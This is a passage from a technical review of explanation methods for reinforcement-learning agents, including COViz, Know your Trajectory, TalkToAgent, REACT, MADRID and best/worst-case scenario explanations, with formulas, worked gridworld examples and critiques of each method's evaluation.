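At every state of a simulated run, COViz saves the simulation and makes the agent take its second-best action. The agent then follows its own policy for a fixed number of steps, after which COViz restores the saved state and continues the original run. Amitai and colleagues used seven steps for cars on a simulated motorway. With fewer steps, the two futures may not have time to diverge, and with more, later decisions increasingly influence the result. A run of 80 steps requires 560 additional simulated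 steps, but the program runs them in advance. The viewer sees both futures in one video, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have been.

To choose which pairs to show, COViz compares the agent's value estimates for the last states of the two trajectories:

$$Im(s_i) = \left| V(s^{p}_{i+k}) - V(s^{q}_{i+k}) \right|$$

Here $p$ is the fact, $q$ is the foil, and $k$ is the number of steps. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a state also ranks highly if the alternative ended up better than the agent's choice. COViz can therefore highlight a mistake, provided the agent estimates a higher value for the better ending.

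Amitai and colleagues also tried choosing states by the Q-value gap, but this worked badly. The agents had a strong incentive to return to their original path, so they went straight back to it after one different action, and the two videos were almost identical. The same thing happens in the gridworld, where C1 has the largest gap but the second-best action there is to push against the edge of the grid. The agent stays in C1, goes up on the next move, and takes the usual detour one step late.

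Choosing better states only partly solves this problem, because COViz changes a single action. Amitai and colleagues note that in continuous settings, changing one action often has a negligible or easily reversed effect, and they suggest forcing a sequence of alternative actions instead. Using the second-best action also assumes that this is the alternative the viewer has in mind. They chose it as the most likely alternative, but COViz can also use the worst action or one the user selects.

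The motorway task has no destination, and Amitai and colleagues rewarded their three agents differently for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the rightmost lane, so there was no single correct way to drive. If the agent's car stays in the right-hand lane and the counterfactual car speeds past on the left, the viewer learns what the agent prefers and has little reason to ask which car did better. When the videos were combined with bar charts of the rewards the agent expected, participants identified the agents' preferences more accurately than with either alone.

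### When every deviation does worse

*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to whole trajectories. Its method searches a large collection of trajectories for the most important one, then changes the agent's action at each step to show why the agent followed that trajectory rather than another.

They begin with the Q-value gap, written $\Delta Q(s)$, and multiply it by a second quantity that is meant to capture the agent's commitment to its path. The importance of a trajectory $\tau$ is the average over all its steps:

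$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \Delta Q(s)\times R(s,a)$$

In this formula, $R(s,a)$ is not the reward. Clifford F and colleagues call it the "radical term" and tried several versions:

- Naive normalisation measures how far the chosen action's Q-value lies above the average for that state, in standard deviations.
- Bellman error is the difference between the Q-value of the current step and the estimate implied by the reward and the next step.
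- The entropy-based version is high when the policy strongly favours one action and low when it spreads its choices evenly.
- V-Normalisation places the value of the current state on a scale from the lowest to the highest value.
- V-Goal divides the value of the current state by the value of the run's final state and ignores the sign, so the term is $|V(s)/V(s_{\text{final}})|$.

Clifford F and colleagues tested these on two standard tasks. In Acrobot, the agent swings a two-part arm up to a target height in as few steps as possible. In LunarLander, it lands a small spacecraft within 1,000 steps. The researchers collected trajectories throughout training, so some runs were clumsy and others skilful. The table gives the averages for the five trajectories that each version ranked highest.

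| Importance score | Acrobot: length | Acrobot: reward | LunarLander: length | LunarLander: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 70.0 | −69.0 | 1,000.0 | 116.87 |
| Naive normalisation | 70.0 | −69.0 | 433.2 | 188.12 |
| Bellman error | 70.8 | −69.8 | 1,000.0 | 117.37 |
| Entropy-based | 73.2 | −72.2 | 871.0 | 121.27 |
| V-Normalisation | 70.0 | −69.0 | 1,000.0 | 120.59 |
| V-Goal | 68.8 | −67.8 | 319.2 | 207.13 |

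V-Goal came first in both tasks. In Acrobot it beat the gap alone by only 1.2 steps. The difference was large in LunarLander, where the gap alone selected runs that used up the full 1,000 steps, while V-Goal selected successful landings.

Clifford F and colleagues attribute this to V-Goal's measure of progress towards the goal. The results in the table give reason to doubt that. V-Normalisation uses the same kind of value estimate on a different scale, and it did hardly better than the plain gap in LunarLander. In Acrobot, if the value estimates are accurate, V-Goal gives larger scores to states farther from the goal. The agent loses a point for each step until the arm reaches its target, so the values are negative and approach zero near the end, but V-Goal ignores the sign.

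A more basic problem is that the table scores each method by the reward of the trajectories it selects. Sorting the collection by reward would find the five highest-reward trajectories, and no importance score can beat that. The results show how closely each score reproduces that ranking, but not that the selected trajectories are typical of the policy or that they reveal anything new about it.

Clifford F and colleagues then choose, from the highest-ranked trajectories, the one with the best outcome, such as the highest reward or the shortest length. At each state along it, they forbid the original action, make the agent take another, and let it follow its policy from there. All the counterfactual rollouts were longer than the original for the Acrobot run chosen with V-Goal, and all earned less reward than the original for the LunarLander run. When the rollouts started from runs chosen by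 the plain gap, some did better than the original.

Clifford F and colleagues count an explanation as successful if the deviations do worse, and they describe the improved rollouts from the plain gap as a sign of a confusing or incorrect explanation. This turns explanation back into validation, because the procedure chooses a very good run and then checks that it is good. A deviation that improves the result is valuable to a developer who wants to understand the policy, because it shows where the agent could have done better. COViz could rank such a state highly, but Clifford F and colleagues count it against the method.

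A user who sees that every deviation did worse learns that, on this run, none of the single changes Clifford F and colleagues tried would have helped, given how the agent behaves afterwards. This is more specific than an average return and may reassure a user who doubts a particular decision. However, it doesn't establish that the run was the best possible.

In the gridworld, for example, the icy route is better on average than the detour when the discount factor is again 0.8. Suppose that the detour policy, which never visits the ice, has a poor rule for that cell and goes left there. An agent that deviates by going right in B1 then steps onto the ice and, unless it slips into the hole, turns back to B1 and takes the detour after all. The average return from B1 falls from 1.14 to −2.65. Every other single deviation along the detour also does worse than following the policy. To find the better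 icy route, the agent would have to change its action in two cells.

The comparison also leaves out the policy's failures, because the method discards them when it selects a run. Since the collection covers all of training, the chosen run may come from an earlier version of the policy than the one in use. The result also doesn't show what goal the agent is pursuing. With the coin in its usual place, a CoinRun agent that always goes right would pass this test on the same run as one that pursues the coin, because turning back or stopping would delay both agents.

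Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers less insight into fully trained agents, whose trajectories are almost equally good, so ranking them achieves little. This limitation is important because developers usually have to explain the finished policy. They suggest looking for the few critical states within a single run and generating counterfactuals only from those. That would make the method similar to COViz, which has the same problem of deciding which states are critical.

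### Asking questions in plain language

In these methods, the foil usually comes from a researcher or a formula. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the user describe the foil in ordinary language. It uses five language-model agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default. A coordinator works out what kind of explanation the user wants and calls the appropriate tool, and an explainer describes the resulting graphs. The other three write, check and repair code when the question requires it.

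Kim and colleagues tested the system on a policy that controls water levels in four connected tanks. Two pumps supply the water, and the upper tanks drain into the lower ones. The policy sets the pump voltages every 20 seconds to keep the two lower tanks at their target levels. Because of the way the tanks are connected, correcting one level can disturb the other.

TalkToAgent can build three kinds of foil. One is the action-based counterfactual, which fixes the action for a period and then lets the original policy resume. For example, a user might ask what would happen if the first pump were held at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds. This changes ten consecutive actions, so it avoids the problem in COViz of the agent immediately reversing a single deviation.

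A behaviour-based counterfactual handles requests such as "more conservative" or "more aggressive". The language model translates the word into a number $\alpha$, and the system adjusts each of the original actions accordingly:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{prev}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

Suppose a pump is at 5 volts and the original policy raises it to 7 and keeps it there. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the conservative version goes to 5.6 volts and then to 6.02. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the aggressive version overshoots to 8 and then drops to 6.5. A separate formula for "opposite" behaviour reverses the change relative to the starting voltage, so with $\alpha = -1$ the pump would go down to 3 volts. If the original actions come from the recorded run, as the formula suggests, the conservative version replays a smoothed copy of voltages that the agent chose for other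 water levels, whereas a truly conservative controller would respond to the levels it encountered.

For a policy-based counterfactual, the language model turns a user's description of a controller into a program, and the simulator runs it in place of the trained policy. A user might ask what would happen if each pump switched between 8 volts and 1 volt depending on whether its tank was below the target. Kim and colleagues restrict the language model to simple rules and have it refuse requests for more advanced controllers.

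Translating language into a simulation adds a source of error. Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions and found that GPT-4.1 assigned 97.5% of them to the right kind of explanation with a few examples in its instructions, and 96.6% without examples. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most mistakes involved behaviour-based questions such as "keep the same action", which could reasonably belong to another category.

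Writing controllers was harder. Some programs crashed, and others ran but did not do what the user had asked. In one case the user wanted a pump at full power whenever a tank was below a certain level, and the program did this only some of the time. A user who saw only the resulting graph could mistake the consequences of a faulty program for those of the requested policy. The system therefore has one language model check the trajectory against the request and another suggest repairs, with up to ten attempts. In tests on ten requests, the repairs reduced both the number of attempts and failures.

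The language model may misdescribe a correct simulation. One user question was whether the opposite action would prevent the level in the first tank from initially moving away from its target. Kim and colleagues report that it did so immediately, but worsened the same problem in the second tank and reduced overall performance. In a sample answer, the language model correctly favoured the original policy, but wrote that the opposite action amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks, which was wrong about the first tank. Kim and colleagues note that the wording can vary from run to run, while the graphs are reproducible, so a careful user should check the text against the graph.

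In the sample answers for all three kinds of counterfactual, the original policy performs better than the alternative. This is unsurprising when the alternative is a fixed voltage or a crude switch, and this result alone would do little more than validate the policy. The trajectories are more informative because they show how correcting one tank affects the other. Unlike in *Know your Trajectory*, the user chooses the alternative, and it doesn't count as a failure if the alternative performs better, so an engineer who suspects a weakness in the policy can test it directly.

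Kim and colleagues want users to be able to name a desired outcome and have the system find the actions that produce it. Some methods already do something similar by searching for a whole foil policy. *BXRL* (2026) describes one that adjusts the trained policy until it roughly reaches a target return, while a penalty keeps the new policy as similar as possible to the old one. The differences between the two policies show which decisions had to change.

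*BXRL* replaces the target return with a measure of a particular behaviour. For example, reducing a driving agent's collision measure from 0.7 to 0.1 might require the policy to slow down more often when another vehicle is close ahead, with little change elsewhere. This version needs no rollouts because it calculates the measure directly from the policy's action probabilities. It identifies the decisions that would have to change, but a developer still has to run the new policy to see the consequences of those changes. Several different changes may be equally small, and the one the search finds may depend on where it starts.

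## Searching for starting states that reveal varied behaviour

Methods that change an action usually start from a state the agent reached by itself, and the agent often returns to its usual path soon after the change. In the 81-cell grid described earlier, a perfect run shows the agent's decisions in 16 cells but not in 64 others. A developer can see what the agent does in those 64 cells by starting it there.

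On a small grid, the developer could try every cell as a starting state, but a robot arm has far too many possible positions for that. REACT (Revealing Evolutionary Action Consequence Trajectories) searches for a small set of starting states, usually ten, from which the policy behaves in different ways. Altmann and colleagues keep the set small because people tire of watching demonstrations. REACT treats the policy as a black box, but it needs the probability that the policy gives to each action and a simulator that can start from any position.

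The two main accounts of the method are the original 2024 paper and an extended study by Altmann and colleagues, published in *SN Computer Science* in April 2026, a year after its first release. The extended study adds tests of the search's settings and of simpler fitness functions.

### From a string of bits to a demonstration

REACT uses an evolutionary algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It keeps a population of candidates, makes new ones by combining and altering existing ones, and discards the worst. Most evolutionary searches look for a single best candidate, but REACT keeps the whole population because the runs together form the explanation.

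Each candidate is a starting position written as a string of bits. In the gridworlds, six bits give the row and six give the column. To decode a coordinate, the program reads its $m$ bits as a whole number, scales it to the available range and rounds down:

$$\text{position} = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{int}(e)}{2^m}\,(\text{max} + 1 - \text{min}) + \text{min} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose the columns run from 0 to 8 and the bits are 101101, which is binary for 45. Then 45/64 × 9 is 6.33, and the agent starts in column 6.

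Four bits can number nine columns, but they give 16 codes, so some columns would have two codes and others one. A random string would then pick some columns twice as often as others. With six bits, every column has seven or eight codes, so no column is picked more than 1.14 times as often as another.

The program then places the agent at the decoded position, runs the policy until the episode ends, and records the trajectory. It discards positions from which no run is possible. It also removes consecutive duplicate positions from the trajectory, so an agent that pushes against a wall for 50 steps adds only one.

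This makes runs easier to compare, but it can also mislead viewers. In one of the test grids, an episode stops after 100 steps and each step subtracts one point. An agent that never moves has a return of −100, but its recorded trajectory is as short as that of an agent that started next to the target. A viewer also needs to see the return to distinguish the two.

### Scoring a run by its difference from the others

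The algorithm uses a number, called the fitness, to choose which runs to keep. By design, the fitness in *REACT* combines three quantities other than the reward.

Local diversity is the share of all possible states that a trajectory $\tau$ visits:

$$D_l(\tau) = \frac{|\{s \in \tau\}|}{|\{s \in S\}|}$$

Global diversity measures how far a trajectory lies from the most similar one in the set $T$ of demonstrations. For two trajectories $U$ and $V$, the program takes every position in each and finds the distance to the nearest position in the other. The average of these distances is $\delta$:

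$$\delta(U,V) = \frac{\sum_{u \in U} d(u,V) + \sum_{v \in V} d(v,U)}{|U|+|V|}$$

$$D_g(\tau,T) = \frac{1}{d_{\max}} \min_{t \in T \setminus \tau} \delta(\tau,t)$$

Here $d(u,V)$ is the distance from $u$ to the nearest position in $V$, and $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance between any two states. The formula counts distances in both directions, so it can compare runs of different lengths.

Certainty is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took:

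$$C_\pi(\tau) = \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \pi(a \mid s)$$

The joint fitness adds the global diversity to the smallest distance between the new run and any existing one in the other two quantities:

$$F(\tau,T) = D_g(\tau,T) + \min_{t \in T} \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} D_l(\tau) \\ C_\pi(\tau) \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} D_l(t) \\ C_\pi(t) \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert_2$$

In the nine-cell gridworld, for example, suppose the set contains only the usual detour from C1, and the search now starts the agent on the ice in B2. Under the policy, the agent tries to go right from there. If it doesn't slip, it visits B2, B3 and C3.

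In the new run, B2 is one cell away from the detour and the other two cells are on it, so their distances add up to 1. In the detour, C1 and A1 are each 1.41 from the new run, B1, A2 and A3 are each 1 away, and B3 and C3 are on it, so their distances add up to 5.83. Dividing the total of 6.83 by the ten positions gives $\delta$ = 0.68. Dividing $\delta$ by the greatest distance in the grid, 2.83 from corner to corner, gives a global diversity of 0.24.

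The detour visits seven of the nine cells and the new run visits three, which gives local diversities of 0.78 and 0.33. Suppose also that the policy's certainty along the detour is 0.95. On the ice, where it has little experience, it gives its action a probability of 0.4, and in B3 it gives 0.9, so the certainty of the new run is 0.65. The fitness is then

$$F = 0.24 + \sqrt{(0.33-0.78)^2 + (0.65-0.95)^2} = 0.78$$

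If the search had tried C1 again and produced the same detour, every term would have been zero. An exact copy of an existing run therefore has zero fitness, which keeps the ten demonstrations from all being versions of the same run.

### Low certainty or different certainty

The formula does not quite match the stated aim. Altmann and colleagues write that they are "interested in trajectories with low certainties", since an uncertain policy is more likely to fail. But certainty enters the fitness only as the difference between a run and its neighbours. Suppose the set already includes a run with a certainty of 0.60. A new run that covers as many cells gains 0.35 from this term if its certainty is 0.95, but only 0.05 if its certainty is 0.55.

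The same is true of local diversity. The paper describes wandering runs as more informative than direct ones, but in the worked example the new run scored well partly because it was shorter than the detour.

The formula may be better than the aim for summarising the whole policy. Ten low-certainty runs would misrepresent a policy that is highly certain almost everywhere, whereas the formula favours whatever the set lacks. But a developer looking for where the policy is least certain should sort the runs by certainty, because the fittest runs may be the most certain.

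Local diversity also means something different outside gridworlds. A continuous space has no fixed number of states, so the formula divides the number of distinct states in a run by the run's length. Unless the program rounds the positions of a moving arm, almost all of them will be distinct, so the ratio will be close to 1 for nearly all runs and do little to distinguish them.

### Producing the next generation

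The search begins with ten random positions and scores the run from each. It chooses parents by tournament selection, which draws a few candidates at random and picks the fittest. Crossover cuts the bit strings of two parents at the same point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. If the cut falls between the row and the column, the new candidate starts in one parent's row and the other parent's column.

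Mutation flips one random bit. In the earlier example, flipping the first bit of 101101 moves the agent from column 6 to column 1, while flipping the last bit leaves it in column 6. The unmutated candidate stays in the population, so an unhelpful mutation does no damage. After scoring the new runs, the program keeps the ten fittest candidates, old or new, and deletes the rest along with their demonstrations. It repeats this for 40 generations.

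Altmann and colleagues chose a crossover probability of 0.75 and a mutation probability of 0.5, both fairly high, to spread out the starting positions. With a low crossover probability and a high mutation probability, the lengths of the runs varied no more than with random starts, but the returns did vary more, because random starts sometimes missed the positions from which the agent stood still.

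They also tried larger populations, from which they would show only the best ten runs. This worked less well, since new runs had to differ from more existing ones, and the runs at the top of the ranking stopped changing sooner. The published algorithm also favours early runs, because it scores each run against those recorded so far and the first few are compared with few others.

The search needs many runs to produce its small output. By the paper's formulas, each generation adds eight candidates by crossover and five by mutation, so 40 generations take about 530 runs. The grid has only 80 cells where the agent could start. A developer could run the policy once from each of them, using less than a sixth as many runs, and then pick the ten runs that differ most. The gridworld experiments can show that the fitness function selects varied runs, but not that an evolutionary search is needed to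 find them.

### Two gridworlds

FlatGrid is the empty grid with 81 free cells. Reaching the target earns 50 points and each step costs one. Altmann and colleagues trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, and always started it in the same cell. They stopped training after 35,000 steps, just after the agent had begun to reach the target reliably, because they wanted a policy that still had weaknesses. From its usual start, the agent took 16 steps and earned 34 points, the most possible from there.

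They then ran REACT ten times on this one policy and compared its demonstrations with runs from random starting cells. The random runs mostly had high returns, since a random cell tends to be closer to the target than the usual start. REACT's runs spread more evenly over a wider range of returns and began farther from the target. The agent still reached the target in most of REACT's runs, but it never did from some starting cells.

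HoleyGrid adds holes that end the episode with a 50-point penalty. The policy trained for 150,000 steps, again from a single start. From that start, it earned a perfect score of 36 points in 14 steps. From other starts, the agent sometimes fell into a hole and finished slightly below −50, a failure that a developer would have missed by testing only the usual start.

REACT's advantage over random starts was smaller here. Its runs covered almost the whole grid, while the random runs stayed closer to the direct routes. However, the returns and lengths of REACT's runs covered only a slightly wider range. Random starts are a strong baseline on a small grid, but Altmann and colleagues expect them to do worse once the search also varies the target or the layout.

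*REACT* describes the HoleyGrid policy as robust because the middle half of the demonstrations' returns lies above zero. This conclusion needs more support, since REACT selects runs that differ from one another. If the policy succeeds from 78 cells in much the same way and fails from two cells in unusual ways, both failures may well appear among the ten demonstrations. A viewer who took these for a random sample would then estimate a failure rate of 20%, when the true rate is 2.5%. If instead the failures all look alike and the successes differ, the viewer could underestimate the failure rate. The developer still needs random tests to learn how often the policy fails.

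### A robot arm after short and long training

FetchReach is a simulated robot arm that has to move its gripper to a target point. Every episode lasts 50 steps, and the arm loses one point at each step unless the gripper is within 0.05 units of the target. During training, the gripper always started in the centre and the target appeared at a random place around it. REACT varied the starting positions of both. It encoded each of the six coordinates in nine bits, which gives about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ possible starts, too many to test them all.

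In the original experiment, Altmann and colleagues compared policies trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps with an algorithm called soft actor-critic. Under training conditions, they performed as follows:

| Training steps | Return | Length of the gripper's path |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about −1.8 | about 0.73 |
| 3 million | about −1.7 | about 0.12 |
| 5 million | about −1.6 | about 0.11 |

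By these figures, the least-trained policy is the worst because it has the lowest return and moves the gripper much farther than necessary. With random starts, the three policies' returns did not clearly differ, but in REACT's demonstrations the returns varied more and had a lower median for policies with more training. The least-trained policy generally reached the target soonest but imprecisely, while the others were slower and more precise. REACT also found an outlier that suggested a weakness in the 3-million-step policy.

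Altmann and colleagues think that the longer-trained policies had probably overfitted, or adapted too closely to the training conditions. This is plausible, because the gripper always started at the centre in training. However, the comparison includes only one policy for each length of training, and policies trained for equally long can also differ by chance. The median also comes from a set that REACT selected for variety, so it does not estimate how the policy performs from a typical start. Random starts give a closer estimate, and they showed no decline. Which policy to deploy would depend on how often the arm has to start from an unusual position.

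This search was also much larger, with 30 candidates and 1,000 generations. If the crossover and mutation probabilities stayed the same, it took about 38,000 runs, or 1.9 million simulated steps. Explaining the least-trained policy would then have taken 19 times as many steps as training it.

### The fidelity score

The extended study also scores sets of demonstrations on what Altmann and colleagues call fidelity, which measures how widely the returns vary across a set. A set with a higher score is supposed to reveal more about the policy.

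Two runs in HoleyGrid show how such a measure works. If both start in the usual cell and earn 36 points, their returns don't vary and the score is 0. If the second run instead starts somewhere else, takes two ordinary steps and falls into a hole, its return is −52. The average return is then −8, each return is 44 points away from it, and the score rises.

A developer who validates a deterministic policy by repeating one run will therefore always get a score of 0. This follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that REACT explains more than validation does. The informative comparisons are with other ways of choosing varied starts, such as drawing them at random or, as the extended study also does, using the fidelity score itself as the fitness.

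Using the score as the fitness can fill the population with duplicates, because copies of a run with an extreme return also have a high fitness. Such a population has little spread. REACT avoids this by giving duplicates a fitness of zero.

The score also measures variety in behaviour imperfectly. In FlatGrid, a perfect policy earns 49 points from a cell next to the target and 34 from the far corner. A set with both runs has a score above 0, although they differ only in how far the policy had to go. But two runs of equal length that pass a hole on opposite sides have the same return, so the score does not reflect a difference that a viewer would notice at once. Subtracting the best possible return for each start from the run's return would correct for distance, but it would not distinguish the two routes around the hole.

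The name "fidelity" can also mislead readers, because in most of the literature it means faithfulness. The removal test that Cheng and colleagues describe doesn't apply to REACT's demonstrations, which mark nothing as critical. The demonstrations are faithful in the sense that the original policy produces them, but so are runs from random starts and a single run repeated.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) cites the extended study for the idea that fidelity measures how well a surrogate policy covers the original. A surrogate policy is a simpler imitation, such as a decision tree. REACT doesn't build one, and the "surrogate" in the extended study's title refers to the fitness function. *ReShap* defines its own score as the percentage of states in which the imitation and the original choose the same action. One of its decision trees matched the original in 78.0% of states. REACT's score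 concerns the spread of returns and involves no second policy, so the two scores aren't comparable.

The abstract of the conference version of *REACT* reports "up to 400% increased fidelities". This figure refers to the spread of the returns, not the accuracy of the explanations.

### What a set of varied starts leaves out

REACT can show that the agent fails from a certain cell, but not which of its actions caused the failure. Two demonstrations differ in their starting position and in everything that follows, so if one reaches the target and the other falls into a hole, the developer has to compare them and guess where the second went wrong. COViz isolates the effect of a single action, but only in states the agent already visits. A developer could use REACT to find a start that leads to failure and then COViz to test the actions along the way.

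Another difficulty is that REACT samples one run from each start, so when chance affects the outcome, the viewer can't tell whether that outcome was typical. In the nine-cell gridworld, an agent that starts on the ice will reach the goal four times out of five, so the demonstration from B2 will most likely show a safe crossing. If the agent slips, the run will look unusual and may survive for many generations. In FetchReach, Altmann and colleagues dealt with one source of chance by making the target's position part of the starting state.

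Altmann and colleagues also did not test whether the demonstrations help people. They regard usefulness as specific to each task and therefore outside the scope of a general method. But REACT is supposed to let a person assess a policy, and a wide spread of returns doesn't guarantee that. A viewer could watch ten very different runs without understanding what connects them.

Finally, the original experiments vary only positions, and in the gridworlds the target and layout stay as they were in training. A search like this would probably have missed the failure in CoinRun. The coin is at the far right wherever the agent starts, so going right and going for the coin produce the same run. A search that also moves the target, as the FetchReach version does, could have exposed the difference. The developer has to decide in advance what the bits encode, and REACT can't find surprising behaviour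 that depends on anything left out.

### Guiding the agent to states it can reach

Placing the agent directly in a new state risks choosing one it could never reach. The agent can reach any state in an empty grid, but a randomly generated state for a simulated car might combine a parked position with motorway speed, and the policy's reaction to it would be of no interest. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by using a second policy to take the agent to its starting state.

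The program first runs the trained policy and pauses it at a random point. An exploratory policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps and steers the agent to a state that the trained policy rarely or never visits. The trained policy resumes from there and runs to the end, and the viewer sees a video of this last part. Every state in the video is reachable, at least in the training environment, because the agent got there through valid actions.

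Frost and colleagues also have a clearer idea than REACT of which states to aim for. They want viewers to be able to predict what the agent will do when it is deployed. Suppose that the environment works the same way in deployment and that only the distribution of starting states, $p_0$, differs. If the exploratory policy, with parameters $\phi$, produces the starting states of the deployment environment, then the trained policy, with parameters $\theta$, will also produce the trajectories that occur there:

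$$p_0^{\text{expl}}(s_0 \mid \phi) \approx p_0^{\text{test}}(s_0) \;\Rightarrow\; p^{\text{expl}}(\tau \mid \phi, \theta) \approx p^{\text{test}}(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Developers rarely know the deployment distribution in advance. When they don't, Frost and colleagues aim to cover all reachable states equally. A developer who expects only small deviations from training could restrict the exploration to states near those seen in training.

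Sampling all reachable states equally lets the viewer estimate the share of states from which the policy fails, using the share of videos that show a failure. With ten videos, the estimate is rough and rare failures are easy to miss. If the policy fails from 5% of states, ten random starts will include a failure only about 40% of the time. REACT is more likely to find a rare failure that looks different from the other runs, but its videos can't be used to estimate how rare that failure is.

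Frost and colleagues trained an agent in a grid of four connected rooms. It started in the top-left room and reliably reached the goal from there, but usually failed from another room. They compared three ways of choosing ten demonstrations. Ordinary runs never entered the room where the agent would later be tested. Neither did runs chosen to include the states where the policy most strongly favoured one action, a method similar in purpose to HIGHLIGHTS. The exploratory policy took the agent into that room, and viewers saw it fail. In a user study, the exploratory demonstrations helped participants on one of two tasks.

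Frost and colleagues hand-coded the exploratory policy in this experiment as a program that picked a reachable cell at random and walked the agent to it. This let them test whether varied states make better demonstrations without also testing how well an agent can learn to explore, but it only works in environments simple enough to navigate with hand-written rules. For a robot or a complex game, a developer would have to train the exploratory policy, and any region it failed to reach would be missing from the explanation. REACT doesn't need an exploratory policy, only a simulator that can start from arbitrary states.

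Frost and colleagues also consider what happens when the environment itself changes:

- If deployment begins in places that the agent could not reach in training, the demonstrations probably won't help.
- If a wall disappears but the agent's internal representation of its surroundings stays almost the same, the agent will act as before, and the demonstrations still apply.
- If actions have different effects everywhere, the demonstrations are likely to mislead.
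- If actions have different effects in only a few places, viewers can't predict the change, but they can predict how the agent will behave after it.

They tested none of these cases. The one with the missing wall depends on what the agent pays attention to, which the viewer usually doesn't know. When researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent mostly carried on as before, so a viewer could have predicted its movements very well from videos of the original levels. But a viewer who believed the agent was after the coin would have expected it to change course.

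### Changing the whole situation

REACT suggests extending its method to new layouts and tasks. This would require a different measure of global diversity, because distances between positions mean little when the runs come from different mazes. The paper mentions the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Applied to moves, it would give a distance of 1 between "up, up, right, right" and "up, right, right", whatever the mazes look like.

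MADRID, the method for multi-agent games mentioned earlier, already varies whole game situations. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies it to a leading pre-trained policy for Google Research Football, a simulated football game. Like REACT, MADRID uses an evolutionary search and keeps a varied collection instead of one winner. It stores the collection in a grid based on the MAP-Elites algorithm, where each cell represents one kind of situation and holds the example with the highest regret found so far. Regret is how much better another policy would have done in the same situation, so a situation that no policy could have won scores low. Otherwise, a search that can change the layout might fill up with impossible tasks.

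New situations come from altering those already in the grid, so a moderately difficult one can lead to a harder one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* tests whether this matters by including two other versions of the search. One keeps the grid but creates each situation from scratch, and the other samples situations at random and keeps no grid. REACT's comparison with random starts corresponds to the second version. The original REACT experiments have no counterpart to the first, which would have required drawing new random starts in every generation and keeping the ten fittest runs. That comparison would have separated the benefit of the fitness function from the benefit of crossover and mutation.

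MADRID searches for high regret, so it collects situations that the policy handles badly. These are useful to a developer who wants to repair the policy. Someone deciding whether to use the policy would also need to see the ordinary matches that REACT's approach would keep, since a football policy with a hundred known weaknesses may still win most of its games.

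## Best, worst and most likely futures, and the actions behind an outcome

REACT varies where the agent starts. *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, Cooper and Bannay, 2023) instead keeps the starting state and the policy fixed and varies only the chance outcomes, to show a user what is likely to happen next. Its method produces three scenarios of a set length: the one with the best final reward, the one with the worst, and the most probable. If the policy is deterministic, the scenarios differ only in how the environment responds to the agent.

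### One state, three futures

Suppose an agent has to walk three steps along an icy ledge. At each step it moves forward with probability 0.8 and slips one cell towards the edge with probability 0.2. The path with no slips has probability 0.8³ = 0.512. It is the best case because the agent reaches its goal, and it is also the most probable scenario because no other path has a probability above 0.2.

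The worst case is a fall, and its probability depends on the ledge's width. If the ledge is three cells wide and the agent starts on the inside, it falls only if it slips all three times, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. With probability 0.48, it slips once or twice and ends up safe but short of the goal. If the ledge is one cell wide, any slip makes the agent fall, which has probability 0.488.

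The scenarios look much the same on both ledges, with the agent arriving in two of them and falling in the third. A viewer who doesn't know the probabilities can't distinguish a policy that fails once in 125 runs from one that fails almost half the time. Printing each scenario's probability would help, but could still mislead, because the worst-case scenario shows only one of the possible falls. On the narrow ledge, the agent can fall at the first step (probability 0.2), the second (0.16) or the third (0.128), so the probability of any one fall is much lower than the total risk. The viewer also needs the total probability of falling, which a developer can estimate from many ordinary runs.

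Length also matters because even the most probable path can be unlikely when it is long. On a ledge three cells wide and ten steps long, the intended path is more likely than any other single path, but its probability is only 0.107.

The exact definition of a scenario lets the user exclude unlikely events by discarding any transition that is less than $\alpha$ times as likely as the most likely one. On the ledge, a slip is a quarter as likely as a step forward, so setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 would remove all slips and make the "worst case" a safe arrival.

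Unlike an average return, the best and worst cases can rule outcomes out, and they are most useful when they do. If the agent can't get closer to its goal from a given state even with the best luck, its policy is inadequate from that state. If the agent stays safe even with the worst luck, its policy can't lead to an accident within the length of the scenario.

### Training the environment as an opponent

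To prove that finding the exact scenarios is hard, Saulières and colleagues turn a well-known puzzle into a reinforcement-learning task. The puzzle is to find a group of people in a network who all know one another. In the task, the agent does nothing while chance moves it from one person to an acquaintance. The state records everyone visited so far, and the reward is the number of pairs among them who don't know each other. The worst case has a reward of zero, the lowest possible, only if the visited people all know one another. A program that could always find the worst case quickly could therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

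In a network of 100 people, a scenario of five moves could produce about 72 million different groups that include the starting person, and one of ten moves about 16 trillion. The problem is W[1]-hard, so researchers don't expect any algorithm to avoid this kind of growth, in which the network's size is raised to a power that depends on the scenario's length.

This result concerns tasks with an enormous number of states. On a small grid, a program can find the exact answer almost instantly by working backwards from the last step and recording the worst outcome reachable from each cell.

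For larger tasks, Saulières and colleagues train the environment as a second agent. Given the first agent's state and chosen action, it picks one of the possible outcomes. A favourable environment receives the same reward as the agent, and a hostile one receives roughly the opposite. Once trained, each produces a scenario in time proportional to the scenario's length. The most likely scenario needs no training, because the program takes the most likely transition at every step.

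That shortcut doesn't always find the most probable path. Suppose the first step leads to a lake with probability 0.6 and to a road with probability 0.4. The lake has three equally likely continuations, and the road has only one. The shortcut picks the lake and returns a path with probability 0.2, although the path along the road has probability 0.4.

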